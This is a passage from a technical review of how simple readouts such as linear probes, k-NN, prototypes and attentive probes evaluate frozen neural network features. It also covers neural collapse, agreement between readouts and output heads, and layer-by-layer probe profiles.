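Normalisation is less clearly helpful for k-NN. With SimCLR, another method based on altered copies, normalising lowered the k-NN score on the Pascal VOC photographs from 73.1% to 64.2%. A likely reason is that normalising enlarges features that barely vary and carry mostly noise, and this noise hurts k-NN as it did in the example with 400 noise axes.

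A fixed rescaling of the features adds no information but removes most of the score's sensitivity to the probe's recipe, so it seems fairer to attribute that sensitivity to the probe's set-up than to the encoder. Lee and colleagues argue that truly general features should work well under any reasonable recipe, which would make the sensitivity a fault of the encoder. Either way, the encoder's scaling is inconvenient for anyone who compares its raw features by distance.

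### Distance and k

Besides k, the k-NN readout needs a distance measure. Ordinary distance and cosine similarity can give different neighbours unless all vectors have the same length. Suppose a new input has features (1, 0), and the stored examples are (3, 0.3) and (0.9, 0.5). The second is closer by ordinary distance (0.51 compared with 2.02), but the first has the higher cosine similarity (0.995 compared with 0.87) because cosine similarity ignores length. The order of the preprocessing steps also matters. Subtracting the mean leaves ordinary distances unchanged but changes the angles between vectors, which can change the nearest neighbours under cosine similarity.

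On ImageNet, the choice of k matters little. Lee and colleagues tried values from 5 to 100, and no encoder's score varied by more than two points. ImageNet has about 1,280 training images per class, so even 100 neighbours can all come from the right class. With only 10 labelled examples per class and k = 20, at least half the neighbours would come from wrong classes.

k-NN scores are not necessarily comparable between papers, even though k-NN needs no training. For the mid-sized MAE encoder on ImageNet, Lee and colleagues report 27.3%, while Marks and colleagues report 26.6% without normalisation and 47.7% with it. *Attention, Please! Revisiting Attentive Probing Through the Lens of Efficiency* (2025) reports 46.1%.

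### How much tuning is normal?

Probe recipes vary widely. *Compressive Visual Representations* (2021) trained its ImageNet probe for 40 epochs with no penalty on the weights, and chose among five learning rates using a validation set. *Vision Models Are More Robust And Fair When Pretrained On Uncurated Images* (2022) used 28 epochs, one learning rate and a small penalty. Lee and colleagues list recipes with 90 or 100 epochs, no penalty, and learning rates from 0.001 to 6.4, though with different optimisers and batch sizes.

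Hyperparameter searches have also grown. *Attention, Please!* tried 50 learning rates for each model on its smaller datasets, from 0.1 to 5.0 in steps of 0.1. It used 0.1 throughout on ImageNet, where such a search would have taken too much compute.

Trying many settings and keeping the best one inflates the score if the choice uses the test images, but on a large test set this effect is small. At 75% accuracy, sampling error on 50,000 images has a standard deviation of about 0.2 points. The best of 50 equally good settings would then look less than half a point too good on average. With 3,000 test images the figure could reach 1.8 points. (Both are upper estimates, because all the settings are scored on the same images and their errors tend to coincide.)

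Unequal tuning can distort scores far more. The 29-point loss for MoCo v3 came from using a recipe tuned for another encoder. One remedy is to run the same tuning search for every encoder. Marks and colleagues instead chose one typical recipe for each type of evaluation and applied it to all 26 encoders, accepting that some scores would differ from the published ones. A shared recipe is fair only if the features have comparable scales, so the normalised scores give the fairer comparison.

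Data augmentation, the random cropping and flipping of images, gives the probe new features on every pass, which should reduce overfitting but takes more compute. Preprocessing should match that used in the encoder's pre-training, so *Attention, Please!* used the official image preparation for encoders trained on pairs of images and text, such as CLIP.

Fine-tuned accuracy depends even more on the recipe. On Stanford Cars, a dataset of 196 types of car, Lee and colleagues fine-tuned iBOT, another self-supervised encoder, and got 92.4% with DINO's recipe, 11.6% with MoCo v3's and 6.1% with a short recipe of 50 passes through the training data. DeiT, which had been trained with labels, scored 88.8%, 88.5% and 80.3% with the same three recipes. Lee and colleagues traced much of the instability to the weight penalty used during pre-training. Lowering its final value for DINO from 0.4 to 0.2 made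 fine-tuning much more stable but hardly changed linear scores. A low fine-tuned score can therefore come from a poor match between the recipe and the encoder, which a linear probe would not reveal.

### Turning many vectors into one

The readouts described so far need one feature vector per image, but many encoders produce several. A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and computes a feature vector, called a token, for each. The common ViT-B/16 model turns a 224 × 224 image into 196 patch tokens of 768 numbers each. It usually adds a class token, an extra vector that gathers information from the whole image. A standard probe uses either the class token or the average of the patch tokens. *Attention, Please!* found that a probe on MAE features scored 67.7% on ImageNet with the class token and 66.7% with the average. Some recipes also join tokens from several layers, which gives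 the probe more features.

An average can hide useful information. If a bird fills 10 of the 196 patches, the other 186 make up 95% of the average. Attentive probing instead learns which patches to count. In the version that *Attention, Please!* proposes, it works as follows:

1. Run the image through the frozen encoder and keep all the patch tokens x₁, …, x_N.
2. Give the probe M trainable vectors u₁, …, u_M, called queries. Each query scores every patch by the product uⱼ·xᵢ.
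3. Turn each query's scores into weights that add up to 1: aⱼᵢ = exp(uⱼ·xᵢ) / Σₗ exp(uⱼ·xₗ).
4. For each query, take the weighted average of the patches, Σᵢ aⱼᵢxᵢ, and multiply it by a trainable matrix Vⱼ, which shortens it to 768/M numbers.
5. Join the M results into one vector of 768 numbers, and apply a linear classifier.

Training on the labels updates the queries, the matrices and the classifier together, while the encoder stays frozen. If a query is all zeros, every patch gets the same weight, and step 4 gives the ordinary average. Otherwise the weights depend on the image, so the readout as a whole is not linear in the patch tokens.

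With 32 queries and 1,000 classes, the queries have about 25,000 weights, the matrices 590,000 and the classifier 769,000. The total is 1.4 million, compared with 0.8 million for a linear probe and 87 million for fine-tuning the whole encoder.

The gains on ImageNet depend strongly on the type of pre-training. MAE rose from 67.7% to 75.6%, and SimMIM, which also fills in hidden patches, from 51.5% to 65.1%. DiT, a network trained to generate images, rose from 32.7% to 57.0%. DINO gained only 0.5 points, reaching 77.8%. *Attention, Please!* attributes this difference to DINO's training working directly on a vector for the whole image, whereas reconstructing patches leaves the useful information spread over the patch tokens.

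MAE also overtook BYOL (a method based on altered copies), and CAPI (a newer masked-image method) overtook CLIP. These reversals are weak evidence about the pre-training methods, because the final margins were only 0.5 and 0.2 points, and MAE and BYOL used different architectures. The comparison between MAE and DINO is more informative because both used ViT-B/16. The attentive probe cut DINO's lead from 9.6 points to 2.2, so most of the apparent weakness of MAE's features came from how the standard probe combined them.

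### MLP probes and learned prototypes

A multilayer perceptron (MLP) probe adds a non-linear layer to a linear probe. *Towards Democratizing Joint-Embedding Self-Supervised Learning* (2023) compared a two-layer MLP probe with a linear one on features of 2,048 numbers. The MLP had about 6.2 million weights, three times as many as the linear probe, and was significantly more accurate. But as in Balestriero and colleagues' example, its best validation score did not always come at the end of training. Whether a paper reports its last or best score therefore matters more for an MLP than for a linear probe.

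In the same experiments, linear probes trained during pre-training gave scores that correlated well with those of probes trained afterwards. This shortcut is therefore good enough for comparing pre-training runs, although the exact scores are not interchangeable.

Another kind of probe learns its prototypes by adjusting them during training to reduce the classification loss, whereas the prototype readout uses class averages. For the two stretched classes, training could move the prototypes until the line between them pointed in the direction (1, 36), which would raise the accuracy from 74.5% to 97.9%. So a high score from learned prototypes doesn't imply that each class gathers around its average.

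A learned prototype probe with one prototype per class and one vector per image is still a linear classifier. More flexible versions have several prototypes per class, compare each prototype with every patch token, and keep only its best match. A prototype can then match a small part of the image, such as a beak, wherever it appears. With 1,000 classes and 768 numbers per prototype, one prototype per class takes 768,000 weights, about as many as a linear probe, and ten per class take 7.7 million.

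### Where does a readout stop being simple?

A flexible readout's score can reflect what the readout learned rather than what the encoder learned. If the encoder returned the raw pixels and the readout were a deep network, the score could be excellent even though the encoder had contributed nothing. *Vision Models Are More Robust And Fair* argues against full fine-tuning for a related reason, which is that it can compensate for poor pre-trained features and so hide their failures. The same concern applies to some attentive probes, which contain an entire transformer block.

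The argument for flexible readouts is that a linear probe uses only one standard vector per image, so it can miss information that the encoder has stored elsewhere. The results for MAE suggest that this happens in practice and that the attentive probe isn't more accurate just because it is larger. Adding a single query of 768 weights to the average of the patches raised accuracy from 66.7% to 71.7%. Adding a trainable 768 × 768 matrix without attention raised it only to 68.0%, even though the matrix has 768 times as many weights. A smaller attentive probe with about 200,000 weights in total scored 70.3%, higher than a linear probe almost four times its size.

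Another experiment in *Attention, Please!* tested whether the learned weighting carries over to other tasks. A k-NN readout on frozen MAE features scored 46.1% on ImageNet and 9.5% on Stanford Cars. After training an attentive probe on photographs of food, the researchers ran k-NN on the probe's combined vectors, and the scores rose to 58.2% and 23.4%. Since a probe that had only learned to classify food would be unlikely to help with cars, this one seems to have learned a better way to combine information the encoder had already computed.

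The number of trained weights is therefore a poor measure of a readout's simplicity, and it doesn't separate readouts from fine-tuning. LoRA, a fine-tuning method that adjusts an encoder's weights through small added matrices, reached 76.7% on MAE with 1.95 million trained weights, only slightly more than an attentive probe uses. A clearer distinction is whether the encoder's features stay fixed. Among readouts that keep them fixed, the choice should depend on how people will use the features. Someone who will store one vector per image and search by distance gains nothing from information that only an attentive probe can collect. The linear score may badly understate what the encoder offers if the user can train a small module on the patch tokens. Reporting both the linear and attentive probe scores is better than choosing one, because the difference estimates how much usable information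 the standard vector leaves out.

### What to report with a score

To make a readout score reproducible, a paper needs to state:

- **The features:** the exact encoder weights, the layer, the tokens and how they were combined, and the image preprocessing.
- **Normalisation:** whether it applied to each feature, to the length of each vector or to both, in what order, and which data supplied the means and standard deviations.
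- **The labelled data:** how many examples of each class the readout used, and which images served as the test.
- **For k-NN:** k, the distance measure, and the temperature if votes were weighted.
- **For prototypes:** whether they were class averages or learned, and how many each class had.
- **For trained probes:** the architecture and number of weights, optimiser, batch size, learning rate and its schedule, number of passes, penalty and augmentation. The paper should also say whether training took place during or after pre-training, and whether the score came from the last pass or the best.
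- **The search:** every setting tried for each encoder, and the data used to choose among them.
- **Variation:** the spread of scores over several random starts.

These details matter most when the methods being compared have similar scores. According to *Self-supervised Benchmark Lottery on ImageNet* (2025), most recent self-supervised methods improve on their predecessors by only about one point on ImageNet. In Lee and colleagues' study, switching between the DINO and MoCo v3 recipes changed most scores by about that much, even with normalised features.

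## When do simple readouts agree with the network's own output?

Agreement is the share of inputs for which the readout and the network's output head predict the same class, whether or not that class is correct. The two can be equally accurate and still give different answers. If each is right on 90% of test images but they make their mistakes on entirely separate images, they disagree on 20% of the test set. High agreement does guarantee similar accuracy, because their accuracies can't differ by more than the rate of disagreement.

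The best-studied case of agreement is supervised training that continues well after the network classifies all its training data correctly. The last-layer features then often settle into a very regular arrangement, in which the class with the nearest average is also the class with the head's highest score.

### Neural collapse

Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) named this arrangement neural collapse in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*. They trained three types of image network (VGG, ResNet and DenseNet) on seven datasets, from the handwritten digits of MNIST to ImageNet. Within each dataset, every class had the same number of training images, with only 600 per class for ImageNet. For each network, they tried 10 learning rates on ImageNet and 25 on each of the other datasets, or 480 training runs in all. They kept the run with the best final test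 accuracy for each of the 21 combinations of network and dataset.

Training lasted 300 passes through the data on ImageNet and 350 on the other datasets. The "terminal phase" of the title starts when training accuracy reaches 99.9%, or 99.6% on ImageNet. The thresholds are below 100% because some training images have wrong labels. The loss can still fall after that point, since the network can become more confident in answers that are already right.

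Write μ̄ for the average of all the training features and m_c = μ_c − μ̄ for the centred average of class c. With K classes, neural collapse consists of four properties:

1. **The features of each class shrink to a point.** Papyan and colleagues measured this by tr(Σ_W Σ_B†)/K, where Σ_W is the covariance within classes, Σ_B is the covariance of the class averages, and † marks a generalised inverse. The measure is zero when every training example sits exactly on its class average.
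2. **The class averages spread out evenly.** The vectors m_c become equally long, and the angle between any two of them becomes the same and as wide as possible. Its cosine is −1/(K − 1), which gives 120° for three classes, about 96° for ten, and just over 90° for 1,000. This shape is called a simplex.
3. **The head lines up with the class averages.** Its weight vector for each class becomes proportional to m_c, with the same factor for every class.
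4. **The head acts like a prototype readout.** Papyan and colleagues measured the share of test images on which the head's prediction differed from the nearest training class average, and found that it tended to zero.

A simplified model gives some idea of why this happens. Suppose training could move each feature vector z freely, instead of only through the encoder's weights. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Inducing Neural Collapse in Imbalanced Learning*, show that for an example of class c, a step of size ε on the usual loss then changes z by

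ε · [(1 − p_c) w_c − Σ p_k w_k], summed over the other classes k,

where p_k is the probability the network gives to class k and w_k is the head's weight vector for it. The step pulls the features towards the weights of their own class and pushes them away from the others. Meanwhile, as with a linear probe, the weights move towards the features of their class. Features and weights therefore end up pointing the same way.

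Yang and colleagues also explain why the classes need to be about the same size. The few examples of a rare class pull its weight vector towards them less strongly than all the other examples push it away. The weight vectors of two rare classes can then end up almost identical, so the head can hardly distinguish them, and its weights no longer form a simplex. They prevented this by fixing the head's weights as a simplex from the start and training only the encoder.

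### Why the highest score and the nearest average coincide

The fourth property follows from the second and third, with one condition on the head's bias. Expanding the prototype readout's squared distance as before, but around μ̄, gives for any feature vector z

‖z − μ_c‖² = ‖z − μ̄‖² − 2m_c·(z − μ̄) + ‖m_c‖².

If the centred class averages m_c are equally long, the class average nearest to z is the one with the largest m_c·(z − μ̄), because the other terms in the squared distance are the same for every class.

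Now suppose the head's weights are w_c = αm_c, with the same positive α for every class. Its score for class c is

αm_c·z + b_c = αm_c·(z − μ̄) + (αm_c·μ̄ + b_c).

If the last bracket is the same for every class, it can't affect which score is highest, so the head also picks the class with the largest m_c·(z − μ̄). The two rules then agree on every input. A suitable bias makes the bracket constant. In a head without a bias, the bracket is also constant if μ̄ is at right angles to all the centred averages.

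Papyan and colleagues prove that if the features have collapsed and the averages form a simplex, the linear head with the lowest squared error has exactly these weights and this bias. They give a similar proof for the standard classification loss.

The derivation uses only part of neural collapse. It needs the centred class averages to have equal lengths but not equal angles, and it doesn't need the features of a class to be close together. If the lengths differ, the head and the prototype readout can pick different classes. Suppose three classes have centred averages (2, 0), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1), with μ̄ at the origin and no bias. For an input at (0.2, 0.1), the head's scores are proportional to 0.4, −0.1 and −0.3, so it picks the first class. The squared distances to the three averages are 3.25, 2.25 and 2.65, so the prototype readout picks the second. The first class has the longest average,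 which gives it an advantage under the head's rule.

Collapse also makes the other readouts agree with the network's output. If all the training features of a class sit on its average, the nearest stored examples to any input all come from the class with the nearest average, so a k-NN readout agrees with the prototype readout for any k up to the class size. This argument needs tight clusters, but only in the training data. A linear probe fitted to collapsed features by least squares is the best linear head in Papyan and colleagues' proof, so it agrees as well.

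### Agreeing with a head that is wrong

None of this makes the head correct. The derivation never mentions the true class of the input, so a readout that agrees with the head everywhere also copies all its mistakes. These are some of the head accuracies that Papyan and colleagues report, in per cent:

| Dataset | Network | Test accuracy at zero training error | Test accuracy at the end |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
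| MNIST | ResNet | 99.32 | 99.71 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet | 88.72 | 89.44 |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet | 66.19 | 66.21 |
| ImageNet | VGG | 47.26 | 50.12 |
| ImageNet | ResNet | 65.41 | 64.45 |
| ImageNet | DenseNet | 65.04 | 62.38 |

A prototype readout that agreed perfectly with the final VGG would be wrong on half the ImageNet test images.

Papyan and colleagues argue that the terminal phase improves performance on new data. Test accuracy rose in 18 of the 21 combinations, but the median gain was only 0.35 points, and two of the three ImageNet networks got worse. Choosing the learning rate by test accuracy at the end of training also biases this comparison slightly in favour of the end.

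### The same answers from k-NN

Two years before neural collapse had a name, Cohen, Giryes and Sapiro (2018), in *DNN or k-NN*, had compared networks with simple classifiers fitted to their last features. They used three architectures of very different depth:

- Wide-ResNet 28-10, a deep image network
- LeNet, a small early convolutional network
- MLP-640, which has two layers and 640 hidden units

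Three networks were each trained on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. A k-NN readout with k = 30, a linear support vector machine and a logistic regression were then fitted to the features just before the output head. In all nine combinations of network and dataset, the three readouts had about the same test accuracy as the network.

Since equal accuracy doesn't imply equal answers, Cohen and colleagues also measured P_SAME, the probability that a readout M and the network predict the same class:

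P_SAME(M) = P(f_M(s) = f_network(s)), for a data point s.

P_SAME, the share of images that the readout and the network label the same way, rose during training and was higher for deeper networks. It came close to 100% for k-NN on the deep networks. On CIFAR-100 this is much more agreement than the accuracies guarantee, because two classifiers that are each right 75% of the time could agree on as few as half the images.

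Logistic regression's agreement with the head is less surprising, because both have the same form and learn from the same labels. k-NN can match the head this closely only if, for nearly every test image, most of the nearest training examples belong to the class that the head predicts. Cohen and colleagues didn't measure the geometry directly, but in the review *Neural Collapse*, Kothapalli (2022) treats their results as early evidence for the fourth property.

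### Random labels

Cohen and colleagues then trained the Wide-ResNet on images with random labels. A large network can memorise such labels perfectly, but they contain nothing that would help with new images. For these runs they didn't use P_SAME. They used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the full set of class probabilities:

D(p‖q) = Σᵢ pᵢ log(pᵢ/qᵢ),

where pᵢ is the readout's probability for class i and qᵢ is the network's. It is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical.

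With real labels, the divergence followed the same trend on training and test images throughout training. With random labels, the trends matched only until training accuracy first reached 100%. After that, the divergence approached zero on training images, but rose and then levelled off on test images. This split was clearest for k-NN. For the support vector machine and logistic regression, it appeared in only some runs.

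Divergence is low on the training images, where the network by then assigns high probability to each random label. k-NN can match those probabilities only if most of the 30 neighbours share that label, so the network must have placed images with the same random label near one another, even though they had nothing else in common. Training features can therefore form class clusters when the network has learned nothing general about the classes.

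In another experiment, Cohen and colleagues kept the real labels but encouraged overfitting by using only part of the training set and removing data augmentation and the weight penalty. The training and test divergences also separated in this experiment, once the network had memorised the training set on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and slightly earlier on CIFAR-100, at 90% training accuracy.

Cohen and colleagues conclude that k-NN-like behaviour on new data is a sign of generalisation. The two do occur together in their experiments, and a widening gap between the training and test divergences might be a useful warning of overfitting, but there are reasons to be cautious about concluding more than that.

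KL divergence can be high even when the predicted classes are the same. Suppose 18 of an image's 30 neighbours belong to class A and 12 to class B, while the network gives A a probability of 99.9%. Both predict A, but the divergence is about 2.1. If the network had given A 60% and B 40%, the divergence would have been zero. So the rise on test images may partly reflect an overconfident network, and the number of changed predictions could be smaller than the curves suggest.

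Agreement can also be perfect without any generalisation. In *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022) show that layers can be added to any trained network to replace its last features with a one-hot code for its predicted class, such as (1, 0, 0, …) for the first class. Every prediction stays the same, but each input now maps to one of K points, one per class. If the network classifies its training data correctly, the k-NN and prototype readouts will agree with it on every input. This is also true of a network that has memorised random labels, whose accuracy on new images would be at chance.

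Agreement on new data therefore can't prove that a network generalises. For networks without such extra layers, it is evidence that new images fall into the same clusters as the training images. Test accuracy measures whether those are the right clusters.

### New images don't collapse

Hui and colleagues mainly ask whether the features of test images collapse as well. They distinguish strong collapse, in which every new input lands on the point for its most probable class, from weak collapse, in which it lands on any of the K points. The strong version is unrealistic if it has to hold for training sets of every size, because one could then read off the best possible classifier from the features of a network trained on ten images.

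Hui and colleagues used ResNet, DenseNet and VGG networks on MNIST, FashionMNIST (photographs of clothing), SVHN (house numbers), and two sets of object photographs, CIFAR-10 and STL-10. For each network, they divided the spread of features within classes by the spread between class averages. On training images this ratio usually became very small, although some networks trained on CIFAR-10, SVHN and STL-10 kept a noticeable spread. On test images the ratio stayed well above the training value and never became negligible.

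When Hui and colleagues increased the CIFAR-10 training set from 12,500 images to 50,000, the test features became more tightly clustered and the training features became less so. They stopped each run at a fixed, very low loss, and expect that with unlimited training the spread of the training features would vanish at every training-set size.

These results are compatible with Papyan and colleagues' finding that disagreement on test images tends to zero, because the derivation of agreement holds for any z, including one far from every class average. However, the scatter of test features makes agreement more fragile. In a real network the lengths are only roughly equal and the head is only roughly aligned, so the two decision boundaries differ slightly. Some images with scattered features fall between these boundaries, where tight clusters would leave almost none.

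The review *Representations and generalization in artificial and brain neural networks*, by contrast, concludes that measurements of feature layers in deep networks and in the brain's visual cortex don't support neural collapse. Some of this disagreement could come from whether researchers look at training images or new ones, and how long they trained the networks.

Hui and colleagues also found that more collapse on the training set was associated with worse results on new tasks. This matters for choosing features, but not for whether a simple readout agrees with the network's output on the original classes.

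### Attacked images

Adversarial examples are images with small changes, usually invisible to people, computed to make a network fail. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Robustness of Neural Collapse and the Neural Collapse of Robustness*, tested how these changes affect the geometry. They trained VGG and ResNet networks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a ten-class subset of ImageNet, and in the main experiments allowed each pixel value to change by at most 8/255 of its range.

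After ordinary training, the features of clean training images had collapsed as expected, and random noise barely affected this. After adversarial changes of a similar size, the features grouped by true class no longer formed tight clusters or a simplex. Most had moved close to the direction of the average for the class that the network now wrongly predicted. A prototype readout would probably make the same mistake on such an image, so high agreement between the readout and the network does not protect against attack.

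Adversarial training fits the network to attacked images generated during training. Su and colleagues found that it produced collapse on both the clean and the attacked training images, and that both sets gathered around the same class averages. A prototype readout built from these averages was also fairly robust. But collapse isn't necessary for robustness. TRADES, which balances accuracy on clean images against stable predictions under attack, also produced robust networks that fitted their training data, but their features were about ten times further from collapse.

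Su and colleagues propose a matching rate to measure directly how well the class averages agree with the network's head. They compute the averages from the training set, then count how often the nearest one gives the network's own prediction on another set of images. This is P_SAME for a prototype readout. On test images, they confirmed that ordinary networks don't collapse and found that robust training moves them even further from collapse.

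### Does the optimiser matter?

Most of the experiments so far used stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the basic training method. Zhao, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizer choice matters for the emergence of Neural Collapse*, compared SGD with five alternatives in about 3,900 training runs of small ResNet and VGG networks on MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10. The important comparison is between Adam and AdamW, which is a standard choice for transformers. Both adapt the step size for each weight, but Adam includes the weight penalty in the gradient before this adjustment, while AdamW shrinks the weights in a separate step.

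The table gives the run with the best-aligned head for each optimiser, among those with over 99% training accuracy. Lower values mean more collapse.

| Optimiser | Spread within classes | Distance from a simplex | Mismatch between head and averages |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SGD | 0.02 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| Adam | 0.04 | 0.23 | 0.17 |
| AdamW | 0.01 | 0.14 | 0.49 |

With AdamW, the features collapsed at least as well as with the other optimizers, but the head didn't line up with them. Even so, Zhao and colleagues found that the head agreed with the nearest class average whenever training accuracy was close to 100%, regardless of the other three properties. They considered this agreement, the fourth property, redundant and left it out of their main results.

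Part of the explanation may be that some of the mismatch is harmless. The centred averages add up to zero, so if the head's weight vectors are proportional to them, they must add up to zero too. Zhao and colleagues show that AdamW tends to break this condition by giving the weight vectors a large shared component. But adding the same vector v to every class's weights adds v·z to every score, which leaves the order of the scores unchanged, so the head can look badly aligned and still make the same decisions.

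Zhao and colleagues define their measures on training features. If the head classifies every training image correctly, its agreement with the prototype readout on those images equals the prototype readout's training accuracy. High agreement then means only that the class averages separate the training data, which is a much weaker condition than collapse. The same applies to *Topological Neural Collapse* (Enbar-Salo and Rocha Neto, 2026), which reports on networks with six hidden layers of 4,096 units trained on MNIST, FashionMNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Disagreement on the training set fell from about 90% before training to less than 0.1% at the end. Kothapalli describes this kind of measurement as a sanity check. Only a comparison on new images, as in Papyan and colleagues and Cohen and colleagues, can show how closely a readout will match the head in use.

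The choice between Adam and AdamW made little difference to accuracy. When Zhao and colleagues gradually changed the penalty from one optimizer's form to the other's for a ResNet on MNIST, the head became better aligned but validation accuracy hardly changed. Their preliminary results for vision transformers were largely similar.

### Larger datasets and shorter training

In theory, larger and more modern networks should collapse too. *Neural Collapse is Globally Optimal in Deep Regularized ResNets and Transformers* (2025) shows that they collapse at the global optimum, but training may not reach it. *Neural Collapse by Design* (2026) describes one way training can avoid collapse. If the penalty applies only to the head's weights, halving those weights and doubling the features reduces the penalty without changing any score. Training can keep rescaling this way and drive the loss towards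 zero without collapse.

On ImageNet, collapse is clearly incomplete. *Reducing Class-Wise Performance Disparity via Margin Regularization* (2026) trained a ResNet-18 on it and found that the spread within a class was on average about a third of the length of the class's mean feature vector. The paper also cites measurements by Papyan and colleagues, in which the ratio of within-class to between-class variation was around 0.0001 for MNIST but above 1 for the hardest ImageNet case. The ImageNet measurement used 600 images per class, about half of the full dataset. The evidence for collapse to one point per class comes mainly from small datasets that networks can fit very thoroughly.

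Language models are further still from the conditions for collapse. Their output head is also a classifier, which predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) and has one class for each possible token. Wu and Papyan (2024), in *Linguistic Collapse*, trained 230 small language models on TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories. The models had between 3.4 million and 205 million weights and made at most ten passes through the data. They had at most 1,024 features for 29,233 token classes, too few to form a simplex, which needs at least K − 1 dimensions for K classes. Some tokens are also far more common than others, and the same text can have several correct continuations. Over half of the sequences begin "Once upon a time", and about three-quarters of those continue with a comma. No model can predict the next token correctly every time in such cases, so the terminal phase never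 begins.

The head agreed with the nearest class average more often as Wu and Papyan made the models larger and trained them for longer. The features of each class also became less scattered. The direct alignment between class averages and head weights did not improve with scale, although the degree of misalignment became more similar across tokens. Agreement can therefore increase well before collapse, but the derivation does not guarantee how close it will come to 100% in a network trained this briefly.

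## How do readout scores change from layer to layer?

A layer profile plots a readout's score against depth. To make one, researchers freeze a network, fit a separate readout of the same kind to each layer's features, and test every readout on the same held-out data.

The number of features usually varies between layers, which makes their readout scores harder to compare. Alain and Bengio probed Inception v3, an ImageNet network whose first few layers each have a few million features. A linear probe on so many features can take up several gigabytes, so they gave each probe 1,000 features chosen at random. That is a quarter of the features in a layer with 4,000, but 0.2% of those in a layer with 426,320. For ResNet-50, they averaged each channel (the outputs of one filter across the image) over all positions. This gives one number per channel but discards where in the image the filter responded.

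### Classifiers become more separable with depth

Alain and Bengio probed ResNet-50 after each of its 16 blocks. These are the validation errors for the 1,000 ImageNet classes:

| Blocks | Features per image | Probe error, first block → last block |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1–3 | 256 | 94% → 88% |
| 4–7 | 512 | 87% → 76% |
| 8–13 | 1,024 | 77% → 51% |
| 14–16 | 2,048 | 41% → 31% |

The error rose only once, by one point between blocks 7 and 8. Deeper probes have more features, which may explain part of the improvement, such as the 10-point drop between blocks 13 and 14. But the error also fell by 26 points between blocks 8 and 13, where the number of features stayed the same.

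Inception v3 had a similarly smooth profile after two weeks of training. Probe scores for a small MNIST network, with two convolutional and two fully connected layers, also improved at almost every step through the network. But its random weights had already reduced the probe's test error from 8% to 2% before training. Improvement with depth alone doesn't show that a network has learned anything, so the profile of an untrained copy is a useful baseline.

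Profiles can also reveal faults that don't show in the final accuracy. Alain and Bengio built a 128-layer MNIST network that was too deep to train normally, then added a connection that bypassed the first half. The network then trained, but it had learned to do without the bypassed layers, where the probes found no useful signal.

### Why can the score rise if no layer adds information?

Each layer computes its features from the previous layer's, so it can't recover anything about the input that the previous layer lost. The data processing inequality states this formally. If X is the input and H₁ and H₂ are the features of two successive layers, then

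I(X; H₂) ≤ I(X; H₁),

where I is mutual information, the amount that knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about the other. The same inequality holds with the class label in place of X.

A linear probe can still improve, because its accuracy depends on how the features are arranged. In the earlier example of four clusters, where the class is the sign of z₁z₂, no line classifies more than 75% of examples correctly. If the next layer outputs the product z₁z₂, one class lands near +1 and the other near −1, so a single threshold classifies every example correctly. The first layer's features carry two bits of information, enough to identify which of four equally common clusters an input belongs to. The product keeps only the bit that gives the class.

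The lowest possible error from a layer's features, R\*, can't fall with depth, because any classifier that works on later features also works on earlier ones after running the layers in between. So if a readout scores low early in a network and high later, the early layer had the class information in a form the readout couldn't use. A falling score is harder to interpret because the network may have either discarded the information or rearranged it.

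This reasoning applies to a layer's full output, but channel averages can gain information with depth because later layers may convert details of position into differences between channels.

### Class centres and clusters

Instead of measuring accuracy, one can ask at which depth a prototype readout starts to agree with the network's final prediction. Ben-Shaul and Dekel (2022), in *Nearest Class-Center Simplification through Intermediate Layers*, define the mismatch of layer j as the share of inputs on which the two differ:

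Λ⁽ʲ⁾ = (1/N) · #{i : argmax_c g_c(xᵢ) ≠ argmin_c ‖g⁽ʲ⁾(xᵢ) − μ_c⁽ʲ⁾‖}.

Here g_c(xᵢ) is the network's final score for class c, g⁽ʲ⁾(xᵢ) is the feature vector at layer j, and μ_c⁽ʲ⁾ is the average feature vector of class c's training examples at that layer. The training and test mismatches both use these training averages.

They measured the mismatch in ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 networks on five image datasets, and in the language model BERT, fine-tuned on four two-class text tasks. Deeper layers generally had a lower mismatch on both training and test data. The mismatch also tended to keep falling after the network had fitted its training data, including in layers some way before the last.

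Ben-Shaul and Dekel then added a penalty in the later layers on the distance between an example's features and the average for its class. This reduced the mismatch and raised test accuracy on STL-10 from 54.1% to 56.7%. But they used the test set to choose the penalty's strength and the layer where it starts, so the gain is probably somewhat overstated.

The mismatch could fall because classes become tighter or because class averages move further apart. Parker, Onal and colleagues (2023), in *Neural Collapse in the Intermediate Hidden Layers of Classification Neural Networks*, measured these separately in a six-layer fully connected network, VGG11 and ResNet-18. The spread within classes shrank steadily through the early layers and then levelled off, while the angles between class averages kept widening through the later layers. The mismatch levelled off later than the spread did, presumably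 because the widening angles continued to reduce it.

On MNIST and SVHN, the mismatch reached zero well before the end of the network. On CIFAR-100, it reached zero only in the final layers, and the spread within classes did not clearly decrease during training. Parker and colleagues used only training images, so these results don't show that the early layers could classify new digits as well as the whole network.

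### Gradual for a linear probe, sudden for neighbours

The shape of a profile also depends on the readout. In *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks*, Doimo (2025) compared linear probes with density-based clusters, using 90,000 ImageNet photographs from 300 classes. Without using labels, the clustering method estimates how densely the features are packed around each image, finds the peaks in this density, and groups the images around them. Doimo compared the clusters with the true classes using the adjusted Rand index, which is about 0 for a random grouping and 1 for a perfect match.

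In ResNet-152, linear probe accuracy rose at an almost constant rate through the network, but the clusters hardly matched the classes until about ten layers from the end. Between layers 145 and 151, the index of how well clusters matched classes rose from 0.02 to 0.4, and the share of an image's 30 nearest neighbours that belonged to its own class rose from 20% to 70%. A k-NN readout would probably have shown the same late jump.

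A linear probe can use labels to find a useful direction even when the features form one continuous cloud. Clusters appear only when there are gaps between the classes, and nearest neighbours share a class only when class differences outweigh the other variation in the features. The middle layers of ResNet-152 seem to resemble the earlier example with 400 noise axes, where a linear probe found the useful axis and the nearest-neighbour readout mostly missed it.

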